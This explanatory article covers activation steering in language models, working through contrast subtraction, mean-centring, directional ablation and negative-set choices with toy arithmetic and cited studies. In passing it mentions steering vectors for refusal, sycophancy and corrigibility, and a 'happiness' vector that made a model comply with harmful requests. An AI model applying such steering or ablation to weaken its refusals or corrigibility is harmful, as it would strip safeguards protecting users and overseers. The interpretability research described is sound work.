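# Concept directions in activation steering: what contrast subtraction isolates and what it removes

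## What is activation steering, and what would it mean to isolate a concept?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. The model's weights, which were set during training, and the user's prompt stay the same. Someone who wants more cheerful text finds a direction in these internal numbers that goes with cheerfulness, then pushes the numbers along it as the model generates each word. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks the procedure into three steps: picking a concept, computing a vector that captures its direction, and adding that vector at chosen layers during generation.

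Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described an early version of activation steering in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, then subtracted the second set of internal numbers from the first. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unaltered model continued with an insult. With the difference added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding a similar vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

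Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" seems like it should cancel whatever the two words have in common and leave only sentiment. Whether it does, and whether it harms the model's performance, depends on the kind of subtraction. One kind is a calculation done before any steering, while another removes something from the model's own activations as it runs.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of these single-step probabilities (Im and Li, 2025, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*), so changing them changes which responses the model is likely to produce.

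A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In GPT-2-XL the list has 1,600 numbers, which specify a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper. The same arithmetic applies in both cases.

An activation contains information about more than its own token, because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that small GPT-2 and Pythia models store part of a sentence's sentiment at its commas, which have no sentiment themselves.

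Layers in a transformer, the standard design of language model, do not replace the activation they receive. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is that layer's computation. The final activation is therefore the token's starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers. This running sum is the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel, one per token, through which the parts of the model communicate. Steering depends on this. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 goes into the sum like any layer's contribution, and every later layer takes it as part of its input.

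### Measuring along a direction

For a simple example, suppose each activation is only two numbers. Two cheerful texts have the activations (4, 6) and (6, 8), and two gloomy texts have (1, 4) and (3, 2). The *centroid* of a set of activations is their average, taken number by number, so it is (5, 7) for the cheerful texts and (2, 3) for the gloomy ones.

The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (2, 1)·(3, 4) = 6 + 4 = 10. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 4) has length 5.

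The *cosine* of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions, and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, and between (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0. In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Tigges and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.005 between a sentiment direction in GPT-2-small and a random one.

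*Projection* measures how far an activation lies along a direction. It is the dot product of the activation with the direction scaled to length 1. For example, scaling (3, 4) to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 1) then has projection (2, 1)·u = 2, and its component along u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6). When u is a sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues call the projection a "sentiment activation". They took the tokens with the most extreme projections in a large sample of web text and asked GPT-4 to label them. For a direction built by subtracting averages, the sign of the projection matched the label 80% of the time.

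### The linear representation hypothesis

All this is useful only if concepts correspond to directions, as the linear representation hypothesis claims. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. The activation for a cheerful French sentence about trains would then be the sum of a cheerfulness vector, a French vector, a trains vector and vectors for any other concepts present. Adding more of the cheerfulness vector should make the text more cheerful while keeping it French and about trains.

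The hypothesis does not hold for every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the counterexamples. Several models arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle, and some arrange the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. If the days lie on a circle, a straight line from Monday through Tuesday does not lead to Wednesday.

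The weaker claim, that some concepts have directions, has plenty of support, but it is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always say that a failed case was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making the claim should name the model, layer, concept and data. They cite a small model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear classifiers on its activations distinguished black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the concept was redefined as "my" discs versus "yours" on the same board. Most work on steering takes the hypothesis as a working assumption without testing it for the concept at hand.

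### Three operations

**Building the vector.** The usual recipe runs the model on a positive set of texts, which show the concept, and a negative set, which do not, and subtracts the centroids:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

For the toy texts, the difference of means is v = (5, 7) − (2, 3) = (3, 4). Researchers differ over which activations to average. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) pools every token of every response, while Tigges and colleagues used only the adjective in a templated film review. If the texts come in matched pairs, averaging the pairwise differences gives the same vector. Computing v does not change the model, because the subtraction uses only activations recorded while the model processed the example texts.

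**Adding the vector.** During generation the experimenter replaces each chosen activation h with

h' = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. Tigges and colleagues started a model on a glowing film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations grew steadily more hostile without falling into complete incoherence. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, point out that this operation applies the same displacement to every input, whether or not the concept was there already.

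Values of α are not comparable across papers, which scale the vector differently. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference by a coefficient typically below 15. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, first shrink the vector to length 1 and then scale it to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the length of the activation it will change.

**Projecting the direction out.** Here the experimenter removes each activation's component along u, the version of v with length 1:

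h' = h − (h·u)u

This operation is also called directional ablation. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies it at every layer and token position, so the model can never represent anything along u. Full ablation has no strength setting, although Khan and colleagues also define a partial version that removes only a fraction of the component. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) notes that the sign of u doesn't matter, so removing "towards cheerful" is the same as removing "towards gloomy".

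With v = (3, 4) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the operations on a running model work out as follows.

| Activation h | Projection h·u | Add v (α = 1) | Subtract v (α = −1) | Project out u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (5, 5) | (−1, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | (−1, 7) | (−7, −1) | (−4, 3) |
| (5, 7), cheerful centroid | 8.6 | (8, 11) | (2, 3) | (−0.16, 0.12) |
| (2, 3), gloomy centroid | 3.6 | (5, 7) | (−1, −1) | (−0.16, 0.12) |

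Subtracting v moves the cheerful centroid onto the gloomy one. Projecting out u moves both centroids to the same point, which removes the average difference between cheerful and gloomy text. Other differences can survive. The two cheerful texts land close to that point, at (−0.32, 0.24) and (0, 0), while the two gloomy ones land farther away on either side of it, at (−1.28, 0.96) and (0.96, −0.72). Projection leaves the activation (−4, 3) unchanged because it has no component along u, but addition moves it as far as any other activation. Addition can also be reversed by subtracting αv, which restores h, whereas projection can't be reversed.

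Tigges and colleagues used projection to test whether models rely on the sentiment direction. Removing it eliminated 76% of the above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

### Three meanings of "isolated"

When people say that a contrast isolates a concept, they may mean that *steering with the vector changes the concept and nothing else*. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside models, tests for this kind of isolation. A feature isolates an attribute, such as the country a city belongs to, if intervening on it leaves other attributes, such as the continent, unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls this selectivity and scores it separately from completeness, which is how fully the intended property changes, because a vector that does almost nothing is still very selective. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite two odd failures of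 selectivity from earlier work: a "happiness" vector that made a model comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias that made age bias worse.

They may instead mean that *the vector contains no confound*, meaning no other property that happened to differ between the two sets of texts. Whether this is true depends on how someone built the vector, so it can be false before any steering takes place. Suppose that in the toy example the first number tracks cheerfulness and the second tracks text length, and that the cheerful texts happened to be longer. Then the text-length component of v = (3, 4) is larger than its cheerfulness component.

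Or they may mean that *the vector matches what the model itself uses*. Lee and colleagues treat whether a concept can be read from an activation and whether later layers use it as separate questions, which can have different answers. Khan and colleagues trained a classifier only on the projections of tweets onto eight emotion directions, in two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and it distinguished positive from negative tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. Removing part of the emotion directions from the running models reduced accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than an equally large change along random directions did. This shows that reading a concept accurately from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses it. It does not show that the models ignore these directions, because the experiment was exploratory, with 600 tweets, and matching the size of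 the changes can mean removing only part of the emotion component.

Successful steering doesn't show whether the model uses that direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors must produce the same behaviour. For small changes, the effect on the output is roughly linear and some directions have no effect, so adding one of those directions to a working vector doesn't change what it does. The algebra is sound within that approximation, but their experiments are weaker support. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 barely changed the scores for traits such as politeness, but a vector of that length may be tiny compared with the steering vector.

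A vector can have one of these three properties without the others, as the toy example shows. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first number, cheerfulness, and ignore length. Adding (3, 4) then has the same effect as adding the clean vector (3, 0), so a badly confounded vector steers with perfect selectivity. The two vectors still have different effects when projected out. Removing the clean direction from (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), which has no cheerfulness, while removing the confounded one leaves (0.8, −0.6), which keeps some cheerfulness and changes the length value.

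In real models too, a feature can respond to only one concept yet change several when used for steering. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express an activation as a few active features out of many. Most features tracked only one concept. Yet when they steered with the best feature for each concept, its effect on that concept was on average only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on the others, depending on the setup. The effects of steering with two features at once added up, so interference between features was not the cause. These were autoencoder features in two small models, so the figures do not transfer to differences of means, but the results show that responding to only one concept does not in general imply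 changing only that concept.

The question "Does contrast isolate the concept?" is therefore too vague to answer, but we can ask what each operation removes. When someone builds v by subtracting one average from the other, what cancels, and is it everything except the concept? When they add αv, which removes nothing by itself, do the later layers still do their other work as well as before? When they project out u, what else did the model represent along that direction?

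## How does subtracting one average from another produce a concept direction?

In 2013, before today's language models, Mikolov and colleagues trained small networks that give every word a fixed vector, and found that king + (woman − man) is close to queen. "Woman" and "man" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other leaves mainly gender. Adding that difference to "king" changes its gender while preserving the sense of royalty.

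By 2016, researchers working on image-generating networks were subtracting the average internal code of unsmiling faces from that of smiling faces. Adding the difference to the code for a new face made that face smile. It also made faces less masculine, because the women in the researchers' photographs smiled more often than the men. Balancing the two sets by gender fixed this. Turner and colleagues cite this kind of arithmetic as a forerunner of Activation Addition, their method for language models.

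### Activation Addition: one pair of prompts

Activation Addition starts from two short prompts, one with the wanted property and one with the opposite property or none. For the "Love" minus "Hate" vector in GPT-2-XL, Turner's team took these steps:

1. They split both prompts into tokens and padded the shorter one on the right until the lengths matched. GPT-2-XL has a single token for "Love" but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs a space after it.
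2. They ran the model on each prompt and recorded the activation at every token just before layer 6.
3. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position.
4. They multiplied the differences by a steering strength of 5.
5. They ran the model on the user's prompt up to layer 6, added the scaled differences to the first few activations, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

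The result is a short sequence of vectors, one per token position. The first vector is zero because both prompts open with the same start marker, and an activation in GPT-2 depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the two activations at that position are identical. The method changes only the activations at the opening tokens of the user's prompt, but this affects the generated words because later layers carry information forward from those tokens.

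Turner and colleagues chose the layer and the strength by trial and error, usually searching strengths from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24 of the model's 48. Their wedding vector had an effect even at the first layer, and the effect grew until layer 6 and then declined.

With only one pair, success also depends on the exact wording. The vector from "Anger" minus "Calm" made GPT-2-XL's text angrier. The same two words in lower case had little effect, even though they produced a vector of about the same length.

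### Contrastive Activation Addition: hundreds of pairs

One remedy is to average over many pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. They covered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction from humans). Later papers often cite the paper under the lead author's other surname, Rimsky.

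Their examples are multiple-choice questions with two answers. One question asks how to plagiarise an essay without detection. Answer A gives tips, and answer B declines to help. To build a refusal vector, the experimenters put the question through the model twice, once with "B" appended as the positive example and once with "A" as the negative one. They record the activation at the answer letter each time and subtract. The steering vector for layer L is the average of these differences over all N questions:

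v = (1/N) Σ [a_L(question, positive letter) − a_L(question, negative letter)]

where a_L is the activation at layer L. The number of questions ranged from 290 for corrigibility to 1,000 for sycophancy and hallucination.

The activation of an answer letter can carry information about refusal because, by the time the model reaches the letter, its layers have mixed in the question and both answers. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations on the two axes along which they varied most. In the early layers the points separated only by letter. From about a third of the way through the model they also separated by behaviour, and for refusal in the smaller model this happened abruptly between layers 9 and 10. When the researchers let the model continue writing after the letter, it typically justified the answer it had supposedly chosen. This suggests that the letter puts the model into much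 the same state as showing the behaviour does.

To choose a layer, the experimenters tested every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1 on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. The experimenters acknowledge that this comparison slightly favours some layers. They scaled the vectors to a common length across behaviours but not across layers, and used the same multiplier everywhere, so a layer that needed a different multiplier may look worse than it is. A vector built at layer 13 also worked when added at other layers. Its effect was even stronger at some earlier layers, but dropped steeply around layer 17.

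They then varied the multiplier at the best layer and found that large values degraded the text. During generation, they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which applies the recipe to Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, instead describes adding the vector at every token position.

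| | Activation Addition | Contrastive Activation Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | One pair of short prompts | 290 to 1,000 questions, each with two answers |
| Activations recorded | Every token of both prompts | The answer letter only |
| Result | One vector per token position | A single vector |
| Where it is added | The first tokens of the user's prompt | Every token after the user's prompt |
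| Strength | Usually 3 to 20 times the raw difference | Often 1 or 2, after scaling to a common length |

### What cancels

Both recipes subtract activations, and the same algebra describes what is left. Call any property with its own direction a feature. Suppose that each activation x is a fixed offset b plus a weighted sum of k features:

x = b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

Here f₁ is the direction of feature 1 and a₁ is how much of that feature the text has. The offset is the same for every text. Averaging over the positive set replaces each amount with its average, which we can write as p₁, p₂ and so on. For the negative set, call the averages n₁, n₂ and so on. Subtracting one centroid from the other gives

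v = (p₁ − n₁)f₁ + (p₂ − n₂)f₂ + … + (pₖ − nₖ)fₖ

Subtracting the averages cancels the offset and leaves each feature in proportion to how much its average differs between the two sets. The formula doesn't separate the concept from other features that differ, so a confound such as text length can dominate v.

This example uses five perpendicular coordinates: the offset, love, hate, emotional intensity and fluency. The numbers for the set of love texts and the set of hate texts are invented.

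| | Offset | Love | Hate | Emotional intensity | Fluency | Cosine with pure love |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love texts, average | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Hate texts, average | 10 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The average of the love texts is a poor love vector because most of its length comes from the offset. Its length is √114, or about 10.7, but its love component is only 2. The difference has the same love component and a length of 3, so subtraction raises the cosine with love from about 0.19 to 2/3. Subtraction also has three other effects.

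Both sets are emotionally intense, so the subtraction cancels intensity along with the offset. Steering with the vector therefore leaves the model's own intensity coordinate unchanged, and may not make a love letter more passionate.

The vector also has a negative hate component, so adding it pushes the model towards love and away from hate. Whether this counts as contamination depends on how the model represents the two. The example gives them separate directions. If hate were the opposite direction to love, −2 of hate would be +2 of love. The vector would then contain 4 of love and 1 of fluency, and its cosine with love would be 0.97.

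Fluency got into the direction by accident, because the love texts happened to be better written than the hate texts. If this was chance in a small sample, more texts will help. When a feature varies randomly from pair to pair, its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. The effect is typically about 6% of a single pair's with 290 pairs, and about 3% with 1,000. But if hate texts really are less fluent, the difference will remain however many texts the experimenter collects.

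Matching the texts also cancels whatever the question adds to the activation. Both members of a pair contain the same question, so its contribution cancels within that pair and doesn't have to average out across many. Panickssery and colleagues rely on this when they argue that changing only the answer cancels other confounding variables. This holds for anything the two prompts share, but not for what changes with the answer, such as the answer letter. If the positive answer is A in 60% of the questions, A appears in 60% of the positive prompts and 40% of the negative ones, so the vector contains 0.2 times the difference between what "A" and "B" add to the activation. This remainder disappears only if the positive answer is A exactly half the time.

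All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that features add up. The formula for v holds at any angle between features, although the cosines in the table would change if the features weren't perpendicular. The formula fails if features interact, for instance if a model represents sarcastic love as something other than sarcasm plus love.

Cancelling the offset also removes information. If the offset in the example were 1,000 instead of 10, v would be the same, so v shows how far apart the two centroids are but not where they are. An experimenter who has only v can't tell how much love an activation already contains. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation of Contrastive Activation Addition. The strength setting alone therefore doesn't determine how much of the behaviour the steered model shows.

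### The offset in real models

Real models also have large offsets, as in the toy example, where the offset is 10 and the features are of size 2 or 3. Researchers measure these offsets by averaging the cosine over many pairs of activations. If activations were spread evenly around zero, the average would be close to 0. A shared offset raises it by making all the activations point in roughly the same direction. This lopsidedness is called anisotropy. In the toy example, the love and hate centroids have a cosine of 0.96, even though their texts are opposites.

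Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, made this measurement in eight models, including four sizes of GPT-2. The average was non-zero in all of them, but its size varied. In the two largest GPT-2 models, it started small and grew over the first few layers. It was also substantial in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B, but much smaller in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Cancelling the offset should therefore matter less in Llama 2 than in GPT-2.

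Nobody in this exchange claimed to know why the offset exists. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (2023), a blog analysis that came before the paper, ojorgensen guesses that it lets a model represent how strongly a feature is present. Models of this kind rescale every activation to the same length before each layer's computation. Without an offset, 0.5 of a feature and 5 of the same feature would become identical after rescaling, so the layer could not distinguish weak from strong. With a perpendicular offset of 10, they become about 0.05 and 0.45 of the total length. The idea fits the arithmetic, but the analysis does not test it.

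### Do paired additions protect the model?

Turner's team reported that, in their experience, a model keeps its abilities better when the experimenter subtracts activations as well as adding them. They found that subtracting even the activations for a blank prompt, a single space, helped.

The evidence for this was thin. The team gave an example in which adding "Love" alone produced rather unloving text, but they added it at strength 10, twice the strength they had used for "Love" minus "Hate". When a reader asked for evidence, the team replied that they had noticed the pattern early in testing and had no experiment to cite. The reader ran a small blind comparison of the two versions, both at strength 5. "Love" alone gave the more loving text 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" 12 times, and each gave the more coherent text 13 times. These results don't support the claim, though one person's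 ratings of a single pair can't settle the matter.

The algebra gives a reason to expect some benefit from subtraction. In the toy example, adding five times the average of the love texts to an ordinary activation, say (10, 0, 0, 1, 1), gives (60, 10, 0, 16, 6). After the model rescales this, love makes up only 0.16 of its length, because the addition brought in far more offset than love. Adding five times the difference instead gives (10, 10, −10, 1, 6), where love makes up 0.54. Raising the strength further helps the raw average very little. At very high strengths, the rescaled activation points along the added vector, so love's share approaches that vector's cosine with love, which is 0.19 for the raw average and 0.67 for the difference.

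A blank prompt should have few features of its own, so its activation is mostly offset, and subtracting it would remove most of the offset from an unpaired vector. An unpaired vector may be inefficient because it keeps this offset. Finding out whether the extra offset damages a model's abilities requires measuring the model's performance on tasks.

### Three jobs for one subtraction

If subtracting a blank is enough to remove the offset, then subtracting "Hate" must be doing something more. ojorgensen separates three jobs that a subtraction can do:

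- *Centring* subtracts the average activation over general text. This removes the offset and leaves the features of the positive set.
- *Isolating a feature* subtracts texts that share everything with the positive set except the feature of interest. Sports stories contain both sports and storytelling, so subtracting the average of stories on many themes should leave sports.
- *Adding a second feature* subtracts texts with a feature of their own. "Love" minus "Hate" is then two steering vectors in one, more love and less hate, unless the two are opposite ends of one direction.

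Algebraically, these are all the same operation with different negative sets, but the choice of set can matter a lot. In the toy example, suppose general text averages (10, 0, 0, 1, 1) and emotional texts of all kinds average (10, 0.5, 0.5, 3, 1).

| Subtracted from the love average | Result | Cosine with pure love |
|---|---|---|
| General text (centring) | (0, 2, 0, 2, 0) | 0.71 |
| Emotional texts of all kinds (isolating) | (0, 1.5, −0.5, 0, 0) | 0.95 |
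| Hate texts (adding a second feature) | (0, 2, −2, 0, 1) | 0.67 |

Centring keeps emotional intensity, because love texts are more intense than general text. Subtracting the average of emotional texts removes it, but because some of those texts are about love or hate, this also removes a little love and leaves a small negative hate component. Similarly, if a third of the mixed stories were about sports, subtracting their average would remove a third of the sports feature along with the storytelling. These cosines depend on invented numbers, so they don't show which negative set is best in general.

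The analysis compares two of these jobs in GPT-2-XL using the logit lens, which scores every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its output vector with a given vector, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. After centring, the sports vector gave "swirling", "clenched", "pounding" and "flames", which might come from any story with overly dramatic prose. Subtracting the average for mixed stories instead gave "applause", "cheering", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

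Steering examples support the same conclusion. Adding the average activation for fantasy stories minus the average for sports stories to GPT-2-small's activations turned a passage about a boy playing football into one about a magical creature at a lake. There is only one example for each steering task, and ojorgensen says a systematic experiment was still to come.

### Testing mean-centring

Jorgensen and colleagues tested centring by itself later in 2023. They write the activation of the i-th token as

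xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

where f is the behaviour that the target texts have in common, b is the offset and vᵢ is whatever is particular to that token. If the vᵢ vary independently around zero, they average out over many tokens, and the centroid of the target texts approaches αf + b, with α the average amount of the behaviour. The average over a sample of the model's training text approximates b. Subtracting it leaves αf, which is the wanted direction.

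This method needs no opposite, which is useful for concepts like fantasy that have no obvious opposite. However, f contains everything that the target texts share and general text lacks. The experimenters asked GPT-3.5 for 200 short stories in each genre, so the fantasy vector should also contain whatever is typical of short stories by GPT-3.5.

The clearest demonstration applied the logit lens to vectors from these stories at layer 29 of GPT-2-XL. Without centring, the fantasy, science fiction and sports vectors all had the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "magical", science fiction gave "humankind" and "interstellar", and sports gave "victorious" and "cheering". At layer 1, the uncentred vectors gave partly different words for each genre, which fits the finding that the offset in this model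 is small at first and grows over the early layers.

To test steering, they had GPT-2-small continue the first halves of toxic comments. They tested one vector made from 500 affectionate paragraphs by GPT-3.5, both with and without centring, and another that was Turner's "Love" minus "Hate". For each method, they searched for the steering strength that gave the least toxic text. The centred vector produced less toxic and more positive text than either the uncentred vector or "Love" minus "Hate".

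Comparing the centred and uncentred versions is a fairly direct test of removing the offset, because both use the same texts. The win over "Love" minus "Hate" is harder to interpret, since one vector was built from 500 paragraphs and the other from a pair of words. Neither score measured coherence, and some of the printed continuations are barely readable strings of declarations of love. So the experiment doesn't support the claim that subtraction preserves a model's abilities.

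Non-toxic comments are not necessarily affectionate, and a centred vector built from them reduced toxicity without raising sentiment much. The choice of positive texts therefore affected what the vector did, as the algebra predicts.

The largest numerical gain came from function vectors, which make a model perform a task without instructions. To build a simple one, an experimenter shows the model worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, and averages the activations. Adding that average while the model reads "England:" should make it answer "London". In GPT-J-6B at layer 15, uncentred averages gave 29.2% accuracy over six tasks, and centred ones gave 45.7%. Most of the improvement came from naming capitals and translating English into French, with minor gains in finding antonyms, capitalising words, and forming past tenses and plurals.

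Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not predict where it would, so removing the offset is probably not the whole explanation. The algebra suggests that subtracting the average over general text also cancels whatever the worked examples have in common with ordinary text, because that average contains the average amount of every feature as well as the offset b. Jorgensen and colleagues did not separate this effect from the removal of the offset.

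## What should the concept be contrasted with?

To build a vector for positive sentiment, an experimenter could take the activation of "This film is wonderful" and subtract that of "This film is awful", which has the opposite sentiment, or of "This film lasts two hours", which has none. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, who give these examples, call a contrast between opposites *bipolar* and a contrast between presence and absence *unipolar*. The labels are not settled, and *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), an earlier paper by Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, calls the difference between positive and negative texts unipolar.

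Other work often leaves the choice open. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a steering toolkit, allows negative texts that are either opposite to the concept or independent of it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) defines negative texts as those that "lack or oppose" the concept, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) requires only that they omit the concept.

### Four negative sets

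A feature cancels if both sets have the same average amount of it, and enters the concept direction with a minus sign if the negative set has more.

| Negative set | What cancels | What enters with a minus sign | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite concept | The offset and whatever the opposites share | The opposite, if it has its own direction | The concept has a clear opposite, and moving away from it is welcome |
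| Texts without the concept | The offset and whatever both sets share, such as subject matter | Whatever takes the concept's place in the negative texts | Someone can write the same text with and without the concept |
| General text | The offset and the usual amount of every feature | Anything more common in general text than in the positive set | Only positive texts are available |
| The grand mean of many concepts | The offset and whatever all the concepts share | A little of each other concept | Someone needs vectors for a whole family, such as emotions or genres |

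Contrasting a concept with its opposite allows the two examples in a pair to match very closely. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a language model to list 100 subjects for each concept, then puts each subject into a template to make pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Only the last word differs, so subtraction cancels the chef and the grammar.

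Many concepts have no natural opposite. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering image generators, contrasts "an elephant in cyberpunk style" with plain "an elephant". Subtracting one from the other cancels the elephant without requiring an opposite of cyberpunk. However, the positive prompt is also longer and mentions a style at all, and both of those differences remain after the subtraction.

Contrasting a concept with its absence also keeps the concept's associations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) built an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. When Lindsey added the vector to Claude Opus 4.1, the model's reply linked the added pattern to loudness or shouting. The vector may have contained loudness, or the model may have made that connection only when it described the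 pattern.

The grand mean is the average of the centroids of a family of concepts. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) generated 125 short stories for each of 23 emotions, averaged their activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to get a centroid for each emotion, and subtracted the grand mean from each centroid. Every emotion had five stories on each of the same 25 topics, so the subtraction should largely remove the topics, along with whatever is typical of short stories by the model that wrote them.

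Some researchers leave the target out of the average. In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024), the vector for a style is its centroid minus the average for all the other styles. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), an evaluation with human raters, also contrasts a target style with the others. If all K concepts have equal weight, leaving the target out changes only the vector's length. The grand mean contains one Kth of the target, so subtracting it gives (K − 1)/K times the vector from subtracting the average of the others. With two concepts, subtracting the grand mean gives half the bipolar contrast.

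The choice of family matters more. If a family of emotions includes anger, fury and irritation, its grand mean is weighted towards anger, and subtracting it removes some of what the three share from the anger vector. Averaging over unrelated concepts is one way to avoid this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recorded the activation for "Tell me about" followed by a concept word, then subtracted the average over 100 unrelated nouns. The cosine between pairs of the resulting vectors averaged 0.03, so little common offset can have remained, though individual pairs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

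### The love example again

Suppose we add neutral texts, with an average of (10, 0, 0, 0, 1), to the love and hate texts from the earlier example. The coordinates are again the offset, love, hate, emotional intensity and fluency. Averaging the three centroids gives a grand mean of about (10, 0.67, 0.67, 2, 0.67).

The table compares each result with two possible targets, pure love and passionate love. Passionate love here means equal parts love and intensity.

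| Subtracted from the love average | Result | Cosine with pure love | Cosine with passionate love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate texts | (0, 2, −2, 0, 1) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Neutral texts | (0, 2, 0, 3, 0) | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| General text | (0, 2, 0, 2, 0) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Grand mean of the three sets | (0, 1.33, −0.67, 1, 0.33) | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Subtracting neutral texts cancels fluency, because the neutral texts are as well written as the love texts. It also adds no hate component. Yet the result has the lowest cosine similarity with pure love, because it keeps all the emotional intensity. Someone who wants a passionate love letter would count that intensity as part of the concept, and by that standard the neutral contrast is one of the best.

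Subtracting the average of emotional texts of all kinds, which is close to a grand mean of emotions, shows the same reversal. The resulting direction has a cosine of 0.95 with pure love, higher than anything in this table, but only 0.67 with passionate love. A high cosine with one feature can therefore mean that the subtraction has removed part of the concept. Choosing any negative set involves deciding which features belong to the concept.

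### Reasoning models and the full dataset

Closely matched examples are sometimes hard to find. For instance, reasoning models sometimes backtrack in the long chain of thought they write before answering, abandoning one approach to try another. An experimenter can't easily find a second chain that is identical except for the backtracking.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used the full dataset as the negative set instead. They worked with three small models that the company DeepSeek had trained to reproduce the reasoning of its larger model R1. They took these steps:

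1. They collected reasoning chains for 500 tasks in ten categories, such as spatial reasoning and probability.
2. They had GPT-4o label the passages that showed each behaviour, including backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge.
3. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, where the model switches into the behaviour.
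4. They subtracted the average over the full dataset and rescaled the result to the length of the average activation.

The full dataset contains the behaviour too, which might seem to spoil the contrast. Suppose that the behaviour takes up a fraction f of the tokens, and that its average activation is μ₊ while the average over the other tokens is μ₀. The average over the full dataset is then fμ₊ + (1 − f)μ₀, and subtracting it leaves

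v = (1 − f)(μ₊ − μ₀)

This vector points in the same direction as the contrast with texts that lack the behaviour. It is only shorter, and the rescaling removes that difference. The directions match exactly if both averages weight the tokens in the same way.

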